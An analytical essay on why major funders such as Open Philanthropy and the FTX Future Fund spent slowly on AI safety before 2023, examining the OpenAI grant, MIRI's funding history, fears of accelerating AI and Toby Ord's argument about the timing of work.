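Few new founders came forward, which is more telling. Beckstead and colleagues had hoped that technology entrepreneurs who sympathised with the fund's aims would start projects if it offered them money and ideas, but most of the promising applications came from people already in the field or in effective altruism. This supports the defence, since the offer of money was widely advertised. However, the call was open for only three weeks. One reader doubted that this gave outsiders with full-time jobs enough time to develop a proposal, and another, who already had links to effective altruism, first heard of the fund in mid-April, after the call had closed.

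The money brought some new people into AI safety. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, received $1.5 million to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators, and a summer course for up to 100 students received up to $490,000. But $5 million, nearly half of the regranted AI money, went to one organisation, Ought, to develop a research assistant based on a language model. By June the fund saw promising signs among the new projects and people, but thought it was too early to tell how good their work would be.

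Plentiful funding also seems to have lowered standards elsewhere. Berger said the FTX fortune made resources look more abundant, which lowered Open Philanthropy's bar for grants when it helped pay for Wytham Abbey, an event venue near Oxford for people working on catastrophic risks. After FTX collapsed, the purchase no longer met the bar, and Open Philanthropy asked the owner to sell. Berger didn't think this alone made the grant a big problem, since a funder that never makes such grants when money is plentiful is probably spending too little.

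The Future Fund planned to review its regranting systematically after the trial ended in September 2022, but FTX went bankrupt in November. Some grantees never received the money they had been promised, and others risked having to return theirs. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for replacement funding, and Cotra spent her first few months as a grantmaker almost entirely on such cases. Berger says the effort led to strong opportunities, though he doesn't say how many. At least some of the fund's projects therefore appealed to a more cautious funder that was raising its own standards for grants.

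Because of the collapse, nobody can tell how well the fund's approach would have worked over several years. Some projects may have failed because their money disappeared, and others may have succeeded more because another funder rescued them than because of the fund's original grant. The fund also lasted only about nine months, while new researchers and organisations need years to prove themselves.

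## Did fear of speeding up AI justify holding money back?

Some defenders of the slow pace argue that extra money could have done harm by bringing powerful AI closer before anyone knew how to make it safe. This is a stronger claim than saying that a shortage of people or projects can make extra money useless. Statements from before 2023 give this defence some support for grants on AI policy, but very little for technical research. The largest AI grant that Open Philanthropy had made by 2017 went to OpenAI, a laboratory that was itself trying to build powerful AI.

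### How safety money can speed up AI

Safety donors can speed up AI most directly by giving general support to a laboratory that does both safety work and ordinary AI research. Even if a donor pays only for safety, the laboratory can move its own money to other projects. A safety funder's endorsement may also make people who worry about AI more willing to join the laboratory. A student who learns machine learning on a safety fellowship can later take a job making models more capable. Publicizing forecasts that AI is near can also attract investors and governments who ignore the accompanying warnings.

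Safety research can also make AI more useful. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen say safer technologies have the benefits of working better and winning public acceptance more easily. Someone who wants more time to prepare would see both effects as drawbacks.

The speed-up that would cancel a grant's benefit depends on how much safety work the field does just before AI arrives, since that is the time the field loses. If the field will by then be doing $1 billion of work a year, a grant that buys $30 million of equally good work is worth making only if it brings AI forward by less than 11 days. If the field will be doing $100 million a year, the limit is about 16 weeks. Nobody can measure a speed-up of 11 days, so people have to argue about the likely effects of particular grants.

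### The OpenAI grant

Under the terms in Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (March 2017), OpenAI would receive $30 million at $10 million a year. Karnofsky would join its board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. (He later dated the grant to 2016, from memory.) In McAleese's data, the main funders' grants came to $43 million in 2017, so this grant was about 70% of that year's total and more than half of what they gave from 2015 to 2018.

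OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with the larger proposal. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It wanted to be close to an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It also thought such laboratories would shape both the standing of safety research and any policy debate once transformative AI seemed near. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to press for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

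Open Philanthropy expected the size of its grant to OpenAI to surprise readers and gave several reasons for it. It was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It thought its AI work would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than groups that only worked on reducing risk. It found plans for ten or more years ahead unreliable, so it preferred a relationship that would help it react to many possible futures over funding one line of research. OpenAI also had other large donors, so it would not depend on Open Philanthropy.

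The organisation justified what was then its biggest AI grant partly by the chance that AI would come early. This weakens the idea that it held back money because it expected AI to be far off.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed its conflicts of interest. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Disclosure let readers discount the reasoning, but Open Philanthropy had still based its view that OpenAI was one of the two leading candidates largely on its technical advisers' opinions, and two of them worked there.

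In its published case for the grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy didn't discuss whether the money might speed up AI. It did record an earlier disagreement over OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI widely, which it thought could be dangerous if some breakthroughs needed to stay secret. By March 2017 it was no longer aware of any clear disagreements with OpenAI's leaders.

### Did the grant do harm?

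The blogger Ben Hoffman, an early critic, inferred in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI wanted Open Philanthropy's endorsement more than its $30 million, which was only about 3% of what OpenAI expected to have. He thought Open Philanthropy had given up some independence in exchange for its board seat. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he argued that OpenAI could do harm even if its research had little to do with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because it would draw money and attention away from groups working directly on that problem.

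A reader commenting on *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* contrasted Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI with the $500,000 it had given Yudkowsky's institute in 2016. Another reader replied that machine learning researchers cost much more than mathematicians, so OpenAI could use more money. That is true, but Open Philanthropy said the grant was for influence rather than to help OpenAI grow.

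In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had looked at messages from around 2016 and talked to Karnofsky thought there was effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the $30 million grant. More probably, it would have run short of money sooner and raised funds and created its for-profit arm before 2019, or its other donors would have given more. If so, the grant may have slightly delayed OpenAI's shift to a commercial model.

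Another participant replied that frontier research is unpredictable, like drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with a 1% chance each time of an impressive model. The effect of a $30 million grant then depends on how much other money the laboratory has. If it had another $100 million to spend, the grant would raise its chance of at least one success from 63% to 73%, but if it had another $1 billion, the chance would already be above 99.99% and the grant would make almost no difference. OpenAI's founding donors had promised up to $1 billion, though it isn't clear how much of that OpenAI could have collected. A participant who had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI company, also rejected the urn comparison, because Vicarious had raised several rounds of money on a good story and modest milestones.

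The money itself probably had a small effect, but the endorsement may have had a larger one. One defender of the grant guessed, in a separate forum discussion, that people with effective altruist motives had brought AI forward by between six months and three years by working at OpenAI. He said most people he talked to would give a lower estimate, and that the grant wasn't the reason most of them worked there. But if the grant accounted for 5% of a one-year speed-up, it brought AI forward by 18 days, more than the 11 days that would cancel out $30 million of safety work in the example above. He still thought the presence of effective altruists at OpenAI was probably good on balance, because they did safety research and gained influence.

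There is little public evidence of what the influence achieved. According to the commenter who had talked to Karnofsky, he made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. The commenter added that it is hard to show what any one director changed. One reader took OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20% of its computing power to alignment over four years as a sign that the grant had worked. Another pointed out that the promise was based on the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, while the amount used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew at that rate, a fifth of its 2023 level would be less than 0.1% of its 2027 level. Board seats also gave limited power over the laboratory. OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within days.

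Karnofsky defended Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI in early 2023 on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in the episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad if nothing else changes. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He considered it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been bad for the world, and said the grant was a separate question because it had given Open Philanthropy a part in OpenAI's early decisions. The transcript is garbled where he ranks the grant against Open Philanthropy's others, and readers have disagreed about how confident he was.

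His point about the likely replacement is the most important and the hardest to check. If another company would have built similar models at about the same time, the grant could hardly have done much harm by speeding up OpenAI. But it could still have done harm by sending worried researchers to a laboratory that used their skills to make AI more powerful.

### Did doubt about harm keep spending down?

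The best evidence comes from AI governance, the work on laws, policies and institutions that Muehlhauser led at Open Philanthropy. In 2020 he wrote in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that his team was often unsure whether reaching a goal would be good or bad. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or it might let countries with lower safety standards take the lead in AI. He was also unsure about speeding up AI, because faster economic growth might make politics more cooperative, but faster AI progress would leave less time to solve safety problems.

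He called this "sign uncertainty", because nobody knew whether the effect was positive or negative, and gave an example of how it affects a $1 million grant.

| | Chance of no effect | Chance of 100 units of harm | Chance of 100 units of benefit | Expected benefit | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant that may fail | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| Grant that may do harm | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20 units | $50,000 |

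The two grants are equally likely to succeed, but the possibility of harm doubles the cost of each unit of expected benefit. A funder willing to pay at most $40,000 per unit would make the grant that may fail but reject the one that may do harm. Muehlhauser wrote that uncertainty about whether pursuing a goal would do more good than harm was often enough for Open Philanthropy not to prioritise it.

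Several months later, in a personal account of his work, he was more explicit about the effect on spending. He wrote that since about 2015 Open Philanthropy had struggled to find enough good governance grants to spend as quickly as it wanted. He gave three reasons: very few people both shared its concern with the long-term future and had the right skills, nobody knew which goals were worth pursuing or even beneficial, and it was hard to design research that would settle this. With clearer goals, he said, Open Philanthropy could have funded more people, including many who didn't share its outlook. Money it couldn't spend on grants above its bar would go to another cause or wait for better opportunities.

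This is a clear statement, made before ChatGPT, that doubt about harm held spending down, but it has limits as a defence of the whole budget. Muehlhauser didn't estimate how much money the doubt held back, and harm wasn't the only concern, since veterans of the field rejected some goals mainly because they wouldn't matter much. The team also grew despite the doubt. Muehlhauser listed 37 grants since 2015 that aimed at least partly at governance, including the one to OpenAI, and 17 of them dated from 2020. He attributed the large swings from year to year to staff time and, above all, to which opportunities came up.

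The evidence is weaker still for technical research. Open Philanthropy noted in the same 2020 article that sign uncertainty (doubt about whether a grant would do good or harm) was less common in grants to machine learning researchers for alignment work, though it did occur. The staff who later explained the low technical spending blamed a lack of grantmakers and excellent projects.

According to Berger and Oehlsen, Open Philanthropy didn't know early on which policies would help, so it funded academic research, new institutions and training, and gave grantees a lot of freedom. They wrote this years later, in an essay presenting the organisation's strategy to the public, but the list of grants from the time fits their account. This doubt may explain what Open Philanthropy chose to fund, but it doesn't by itself explain a small budget, because research and training also cost money.

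There is very little evidence that the OpenAI grant made Open Philanthropy more cautious. Recorded grants fell sharply in 2018, but mostly because the whole OpenAI grant was recorded under 2017. Muehlhauser didn't mention the grant as a lesson in either of his accounts, and Karnofsky was still defending it six years after making it. Nobody involved appears to have said publicly that regret over OpenAI slowed later giving.

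### Keeping quiet about timelines

Fear of speeding up AI did affect what some people said. The commenter who recalled the private event in 2018, under Yudkowsky's post about Open Philanthropy's past beliefs, said the speakers were about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or whom it treated as senior advisers. They wanted confidentiality because they feared that speaking openly about short timelines would convince others that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous.

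The fear was reasonable, but if the people who expected AI soon wouldn't say so, other donors had less reason to give quickly and researchers had less reason to change fields. Secrecy may therefore have made the shortage of people worse, though we can't tell how much from one person's memory of a confidential event. The silence wasn't complete, since Karnofsky had published his own estimate in 2016, and Open Philanthropy cited early arrival when it explained the OpenAI grant.

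Secrecy is also a poor explanation for holding money back, because a funder can pay for a doctoral student or a mathematician without announcing when it expects AI to arrive.

### Safety donors who invested in AI companies

Several AI safety donors also put money into companies building AI. OpenAI listed Tallinn among its new donors while it was still raising money as a nonprofit. He and Moskovitz later invested in the first funding round of Anthropic, which Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues founded after leaving OpenAI. According to a critic of the investments, Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to take part. About a year later, Bankman-Fried invested $500 million through FTX for non-voting shares, more than four times what the main funders gave to AI safety in 2022. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, as he discusses in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to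 make AI safer*.

Tallinn has summed up his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and said that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute follow similar ones. A good argument for this policy is that if AI advances quickly, the shares rise in value just when safety work most needs money. Tallinn also believes that Anthropic would have raised the same amount without him, perhaps at a better price. He conceded that having investors who cared about safety might have helped the company recruit at the start, and said that the risk of signalling approval had made him hesitate.

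His critic replied that investors endorse a company by investing in it, and then find it harder to criticise the company in public. The critic also argued that Moskovitz and Tallinn's investments had made it easier for another company to enter the race.

These investments don't prove that the fear of speeding up AI was insincere. Tallinn says that uncertainty about whether a grant will help or harm comes up repeatedly in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's debates. But when someone asked why the fund hadn't given more, he mentioned the price of cryptocurrency and how easily he could sell his assets, and added that about half of his giving didn't appear on the fund's website.

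The investments make the defence harder to maintain. If an AI company can easily replace $30 million or more from one investor, a $100,000 grant to a safety researcher is unlikely to speed up AI noticeably. If small signals of approval matter a great deal, they are a stronger reason to avoid owning shares in a leading laboratory than to avoid funding safety research at a university. A donor could reasonably believe that the investments were harmless and still reject a few risky grants, but it is much harder to justify both the investments and a general reluctance to fund safety.

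### Which grants does the fear rule out?

The argument for holding money back is strongest against general support for laboratories and research that makes current models more useful. It has some force against training programmes whose graduates mostly join AI companies and against publicity about how soon AI will arrive. It has little force against mathematical theory that nobody knows how to use in a product, security that stops thieves from copying a model, or research on which policies would work.

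Muehlhauser had more doubts about policy goals than about technical alignment, often because of possible side effects, such as moving AI development to less careful countries. These doubts gave him a reason to study a regulation before campaigning for it, but not to withhold funding for the study.

In his own example, a study that could tell a funder in advance whether the risky grant would do harm would let it avoid the bad outcome, raising the expected benefit from 20 units to 40. At $25,000 a unit, that information is worth $500,000 for each $1 million grant. Doubt about harm can therefore be a reason to spend more on research, if the research can resolve it. Muehlhauser wasn't sure that it could. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing goals with experienced people and found very little agreement, even on whether faster or slower progress would be safer. A reader objected that some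 goals were plainly good, such as preparing officials to make sound decisions in a crisis. Muehlhauser replied that people in the field didn't agree even about those.

Theory is among the work least likely to speed up AI, so Open Philanthropy's treatment of it helps test whether fear of speeding up AI held money back. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI 60 times as much as it had given Yudkowsky's institute the year before. A commenter on *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* quotes Open Philanthropy's explanation that the institute's research had "little potential" to reduce the risks compared with other directions. The funder based this judgment on the quality and promise of the work, not on fear of speeding up AI.

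Defenders can answer that few people had the judgement to tell safe grants from harmful ones. Grantmakers have to guess how a company might use a result or where a student will work in five years, and Favaloro had trouble hiring people who could assess technical grants at all. The Future Fund's staff usually checked a regrant for possible harm within 72 hours, but such a quick check may not be reliable, and many of the important effects take years to appear.

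This answer explains caution about difficult cases better than it explains low spending overall. Some work was easy to judge. For example, protecting AI models from theft is unlikely to help anyone build them faster, and it could slow down whoever would have stolen them. Yet Berger admitted in March 2025 that this work had lacked a clear owner inside Open Philanthropy, which is a failure of organisation rather than a sign of fear.

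## Would more money before 2023 have bought good research?

Even if funders had found more people to pay and done no harm by paying them, the extra money might have bought poor research. Some defenders of the slow pace say a high funding bar protected a small field from weak work. Others say safety research was worth much less before there were capable language models to study, so early spending achieved little.

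### What does weak research cost?

A funder with billions of dollars could afford many bad grants if they only wasted money, so the high bar is a good defence of slow spending only if weak work does further damage. Newcomers might waste years building on it. Academics might judge the whole field by it and stay away, when the field needed professors to train its students.

Open Philanthropy believed something like this had already happened with Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2016 it wrote that MIRI's way of talking about AI risk had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the subject, or afraid that working on it would link them to MIRI. It did not say how many researchers had reacted this way. Its complaint was also about undiplomatic communication and some unprofessional behaviour, which a stricter standard for research would not have prevented.

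A made-up example shows how much damage weak projects must do for the defence of slower spending to hold. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, 20 of them good, and its reviewers judge each one correctly 80% of the time. If one favourable review is enough, the funder backs 16 good projects and 16 weak ones. If it requires two independent favourable reviews, it backs about 13 good projects and 3 weak ones. The stricter rule therefore gives up about 3 good projects to avoid about 13 weak ones. That trade is worthwhile only if the value of a good project is less than four times the combined loss from a weak one, counting both the money spent and the damage done.

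Research projects are probably more unequal than that. Open Philanthropy justified its OpenAI grant by citing a small chance of a very large effect. A funder who reasons this way should usually prefer the looser rule, unless weak projects do serious damage.

The strict funder in the example also can't see which good projects it is missing. It turns down about 7 of the 20 good projects, most of which never happen, and it sees only that four out of five of its grants went well. To learn whether its bar is too high, it would have to fund some proposals just below the bar or track what rejected applicants do with money from elsewhere.

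### The 2016 review of MIRI

MIRI is a useful test of the bar because both sides published their reasoning. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and turned to full-time technical research in 2013. Its main programme, Agent Foundations, looked for mathematical principles that would make very capable AI systems reliable. Much of this work concerned "logical uncertainty", the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that take too much computation to check. Someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of pi might say there is a one in ten chance that it is a 7, but turning that intuition into a general theory is hard.

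Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best results from the previous 18 months and received five. Two of its four technical advisers read each of the four written papers. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's programme, and the staff and advisers then met for a whole day to compare impressions.

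Most reviewers found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the clear exception of one paper. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what one might expect from an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student over one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's language models. Putting more weight on early arrival would therefore have given Open Philanthropy less reason to fund MIRI.

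A grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 for one year. It thought it could have argued for any yearly amount between zero and $1.5 million, and chose the one that would best signal its attitude.

It had several reasons for giving anything at all. It was unsure of its verdict because few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI might also bring more technical people into the field, and it had written in depth about the problem of giving AI systems the right values as early as 2001, when very few others paid attention.

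MIRI (2016) accepted that the reviews were generally negative and called the criticisms reasonable on the whole. It had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without more discussion than they had time for. That prediction is a weak defence, since MIRI expected the same reaction whether or not it had made much progress. Its better reply was that two of the papers the reviewers thought unimportant had led directly to a stronger result, "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements and improving them over time.

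### How the MIRI grants grew

Open Philanthropy changed its mind about the amount within about a year, and in October 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) attributed the change largely to one very positive review of logical induction, by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation. It was still sceptical because of its advisers' views, but it now saw a stronger case that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It also worried less that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because it had made several other AI grants in the meantime.

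| Award | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.5 million | 1 year | $0.5 million |
| 2017 | $3.75 million | 3 years | $1.25 million |
| 2019 | $2.65 million | 2 years | $1.33 million |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | 2 years | $3.85 million |

The awards total $14.6 million, and some cover overlapping periods. MIRI (2020) expected $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy in 2020 and 2021, about 60% of its budget. That was nearly three times the amount Open Philanthropy had thought too generous in 2016. About $1.46 million of the last award came from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, rather than from the main donors.

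Open Philanthropy gave thin reasons for the later awards. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* explains that the pros and cons looked much as before, and that a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. It gave the same explanation in 2020. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had expected to stop funding the institute within two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research. The 2017 review may have supplied that case, but it doesn't explain why the yearly amount tripled afterwards.

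These grants are poor evidence of a steady, reliable funding standard. A single new reviewer was enough to multiply the yearly amount by two and a half, so the careful verdict of 2016 must have been very uncertain. The worry about endorsement also came partly from how few grants Open Philanthropy had made. Outsiders read a lot into each grant when a funder has made only a handful in a field, and making more grants can reduce this problem.

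MIRI could have used more money in 2016. Its fundraiser that autumn fell $160,000 short of its target, although donors made up the gap by the end of the year. It is much less clear whether more money would have bought good research. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the main line of research it had started in 2017 had largely failed. This programme was newer than the one the reviewers had judged, so its failure doesn't prove them right about Agent Foundations, but it makes it hard to argue that much was lost because the first grant was small.

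### What happened when funders asked for proposals

The funding bar could have excluded good work only if there was good work to fund. Open Philanthropy tested this in October 2021, when it invited proposals for alignment research on deep learning systems. Asya Bergal's post *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal 2021) listed four directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and making AI truthful. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered up to $1 million over two years and closed in mid-January, after less than twelve weeks.

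Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) puts the resulting awards at $16.6 million. Open Philanthropy's notice of the same title (2022) gives $14.5 million, perhaps because it is an older version. Either figure is more than half of the $25 million Cotra estimated for all of Open Philanthropy's technical grants in 2022. The recipients included interpretability researchers at Stanford, Princeton, the University of Toronto and the Technion in Israel.

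When Open Philanthropy asked for proposals, it quickly found a large amount of work that met its standards, some of it from the mainstream academics who had supposedly been put off by weak research. Defenders of the slower spending can fairly answer that deep learning had advanced a great deal by 2021, and that a similar call in 2017 would have attracted fewer good proposals.

The acceptance rates people quote for the Long-Term Future Fund, 19% for one round in 2021 and 54% for another, probably measure different things, so they don't show that the fund became almost three times as lenient within a year. The 54% reported by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues leaves out "desk rejections", applications that staff turn down without a full assessment. The 19% seems to include them. In *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now* (March 2021), abergal counted 129 applications,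 of which the fund had desk-rejected 33, and guessed that it would approve 20 to 30. Twenty-five approvals would be 19% of all the applications but 26% of those that got a full assessment.

If the fund desk-rejected the same proportion in the later round, it approved about 40% of all the applications it received. In April 2019 it had approved 13 of 91, or 14%. The rate therefore rose steeply, but the cause could be better applicants, lower standards or more money to give away.

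The fund's bank balance is better evidence about its bar than its acceptance rate is. In March 2021 Bergal expected that month's round to use up most of the money the fund held. Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) adds that the fund hoped to spend $3–8 million that year, up from $1.4 million in 2020, and had asked the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $1–1.5 million to help fill the gap. Its managers had found more grants they wanted to make than they could safely pay for, and the shortfall was less than 0.01% of the roughly $22.5 billion that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had. The shortfall was small and may have been brief, but it shows that at least some work above one experienced funder's bar was waiting for money.

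### Ord on when work counts most

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord set out the argument about timing in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), before Open Philanthropy had funded any AI safety work. He described five effects that change the value of an hour's work depending on when someone does it.

- Nearsightedness: people see distant dangers less clearly. Someone who works on AI safety decades early may choose the wrong problem, or solve one that other researchers would have solved anyway.
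- Course setting: if a movement is heading in the wrong direction, an early correction saves more effort than a late one.
- Self-improvement: a person who trains early has more years in which to use the training, and an organisation that becomes more efficient early benefits for longer.
- Growth: early work can create more workers or more money later. Ord thought that an hour spent on building a movement could well produce a hundred extra hours of later work.
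- Serial depth: some research has to happen in stages, because each step depends on the one before. Adding people at the end can't replace the missing years.

Nearsightedness is the only one of the five that favours waiting. Ord still thought it could be very strong, and guessed that specific research done then might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. But work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much if done early. He relied on a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers, which left 25 to 35 years to prepare.

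These numbers are guesses, but if research does become ten times as valuable over 25 years, a dollar buys about 10% more of it each year. Under the earlier break-even rule, a donor who earns 7% should then hold research money back unless AI has more than about a 15% chance of arriving each year. None of the pre-ChatGPT forecasts discussed above comes close to that. But the calculation assumes steady improvement. If most of the improvement comes in the last few years before dangerous AI, a donor who doesn't know the date may wait too long and miss it.

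Ord's argument defends low spending only on specific research. He recommended building up people, skills and influence for a decade before doing more of the research. A funder who took his advice in 2014 would have put more money into students, training and new institutions, which is close to what the critics wanted.

He did warn that a movement which grew too fast could fill up with noise, lose sight of its values or collapse. That is a reason to recruit carefully, and it partly supports the high bar in field-building as well as research. He also thought some early research was needed to find out whether a danger was real, win academic respect and give supporters something concrete. A commenter put this last point more sharply, arguing that doing interesting research attracts researchers, while only talking about doing it attracts people who like to talk.

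When the Effective Altruism Forum revived Ord's essay in January 2026, it asked readers whether the movement should have invested more in growth over the past decade at the expense of research. A reader called Mjreard leaned towards yes, saying the movement still lacked the talent and power that big problems require. A few comments can't settle the question, but they show that Ord's view still has supporters after a decade.

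### Is research near the danger worth ten times as much?

Some people on the AI safety forums make a claim similar to Ord's, but without his long forecast. They think work done shortly before a catastrophe is at least ten times as valuable as most of the field's work so far. *Slowing AI* lists several reasons why the last period might matter more. Researchers will have more powerful models to experiment on and a better idea of what the dangerous systems look like. AI companies and governments will probably take the risks more seriously, and the field will be larger. But the post calls the size of the difference unclear, even for particular goals.

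The tenfold gap is supposed to describe most early work, and the average gap may be smaller. Suppose 90 early projects are each worth a tenth of a late one, and 10 are each worth two late ones. The average early project is then worth 29% of a late one, a gap of about three and a half times. If funders can recognise those 10 in advance, they have a good reason to keep a high bar. Otherwise, they have to fund many ordinary projects to get the exceptional ones. The MIRI reviews suggest that exceptional projects were difficult to recognise.

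The late period will also be more crowded. A commenter on Ord's essay pointed out that if AI might arrive in either 10 or 50 years, someone who starts now can do a larger share of all the work done before the early date. One reply is that this advantage cancels out, because whoever solves the easy problems first leaves harder ones for everyone else. That is right only if AI comes late enough for later researchers to work on those harder problems.

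Early money can also pay to recruit people who will do research later. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. If recruits bring in others at that rate, one extra person becomes between 2.6 and 9.3 people after ten years. At the top of that range, recruiting early nearly makes up for a tenfold difference in the value of each person's research. But growth slows once a movement has reached the people most likely to join, and much of it might have happened without the extra recruit.

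Serial depth is harder to assess. Ord was least certain about it, and the business examples that he knew of involved delays of at most a couple of years, whereas training new supervisors takes much longer. Logical induction is a small example from research, since MIRI could not have skipped the two earlier papers. A funder who judged each paper separately would have seen little reason to continue.

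### What did early grants produce?

Grantees mix general grants with their other money, so it is rarely possible to say what a given grant bought. A few cases give some idea.

The $5.5 million grant that launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016 looks like a success, mainly because of the people the centre trained. Adam Gleave, for example, took his doctorate there, was helping to choose the Long-Term Future Fund's grants by 2021, and then co-founded FAR AI, a nonprofit that does safety research. He went from new student to leading an organisation in about five years. Gleave might have entered the field anyway, and the centre's less successful students are harder to trace, but his career is the kind of result that advocates of early field-building would expect.

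OpenAI's early safety research also mattered, though little of it was due to Open Philanthropy's $30 million. In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method of training AI from human feedback. People compare pairs of a system's attempts at a task, and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. The researchers tested it on video games and simulated robots, years before there were capable language models. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT.

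This is a strong counterexample to the idea that early research was bound to become obsolete. But Open Philanthropy made its grant only three months before the paper came out, so the grant can't have paid for most of the work. The method also made language models much more useful, which is the side effect that concerned people who feared speeding up AI.

Ought's results are harder to judge. According to Longterm Wiki's *Ought — General Support (2020)*, Open Philanthropy gave the organisation $1.59 million in 2020. Ought was studying "factored cognition", which means breaking a difficult question into small parts that separate people or machines can answer, in the hope that humans could then check the reasoning of an AI more capable than themselves. The Future Fund's later $5 million was for Ought's research assistant. Such a tool is obviously useful to researchers, but it is much less clear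 that it makes advanced AI safer.

MIRI, which received $14.6 million from Open Philanthropy, is the clearest disappointment. The result that did most to persuade Open Philanthropy to give more was logical induction, which MIRI had discovered before the first grant, so the grants can't have paid for the discovery. MIRI also kept much of its later research private, so it is difficult for outsiders to know what the larger grants bought.

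These are four well-known cases out of many. Answering the question would require comparing funded groups with similar groups that got no money, and nobody did that. The cases do suggest that expensive early research could fail even after careful review, and that funding people was safer than funding any one theory.

### Which early spending do the defences cover?

The timing argument is strongest for experiments on the AI models of the day. A detailed study of how a 2016 image classifier fails may teach researchers little about a language model, and a funder who waited could pay for the same study on a better system. The argument is weaker for theory meant to apply to any advanced AI, because that work doesn't require powerful models and may take years of steps that must be done in order. For theory, the defence of slow spending has to rest on the bar for funding, and Open Philanthropy had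 reasonable grounds in 2016 to doubt that MIRI's theory would prove useful.

Both arguments are weak against doctoral fellowships and grants to professors. Universities control quality through admissions, supervision and peer review, and a trained researcher can move to new problems when better models arrive. A student funded for five years from 2016 would have finished just before language models became the field's main subject. Funders can also accept many failures among small retraining grants, such as the $150,000 that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI to help people move into AI safety.

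Whether to start new organisations is harder to judge. A badly run one can waste its staff's time and damage the field's reputation, which is a good reason for high standards. But a good one takes years to build, so a funder that waits until the research is urgent will have fewer places to send its money.

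## What did the later increase in spending show?

In March 2025 Berger conceded part of the critics' case. Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, and he wrote, "In retrospect, I think that rate of spending was too slow". He added that the organisation should have expanded this work sooner and more aggressively, and was trying to catch up. It then roughly tripled its technical grants in a year. Some of the defences include predictions about what should happen when a funder expands its grants that quickly.

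### What Berger admitted

Berger said Open Philanthropy had spent slowly because it had trouble hiring qualified senior staff and was disappointed by the results of its earlier technical grants. He thought the disappointment had influenced the budget for too long, because AI progress was changing what technical research could achieve and the organisation "didn't update fast enough". More capable models let researchers run experiments on dangers they could previously only argue about.

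On this diagnosis, the mistake began only when better models changed the prospects for research. Before then, poor results were a sensible reason for caution. Berger didn't say when the change happened. If it was around the release of ChatGPT, the slow period he had in mind lasted about two years. He also didn't concede any mistake in Open Philanthropy's first years. In the same article he called its 2016 view of AI, and the field-building it paid for, "very prescient in hindsight".

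He also admitted that Open Philanthropy had probably been too slow to hire dedicated staff to work on protecting AI models from theft, although it had recognised early that this mattered. Disappointing technical research doesn't explain that delay, and he didn't claim that the organisation had tried to fill such a post and failed.

His reasons did not include fear of speeding up AI. He did wonder whether avoidable oversteps by safety advocates in policy work had contributed to the organised opposition to AI regulation in 2024. That concern gives some support to caution about political campaigns, but it doesn't support holding back research grants.

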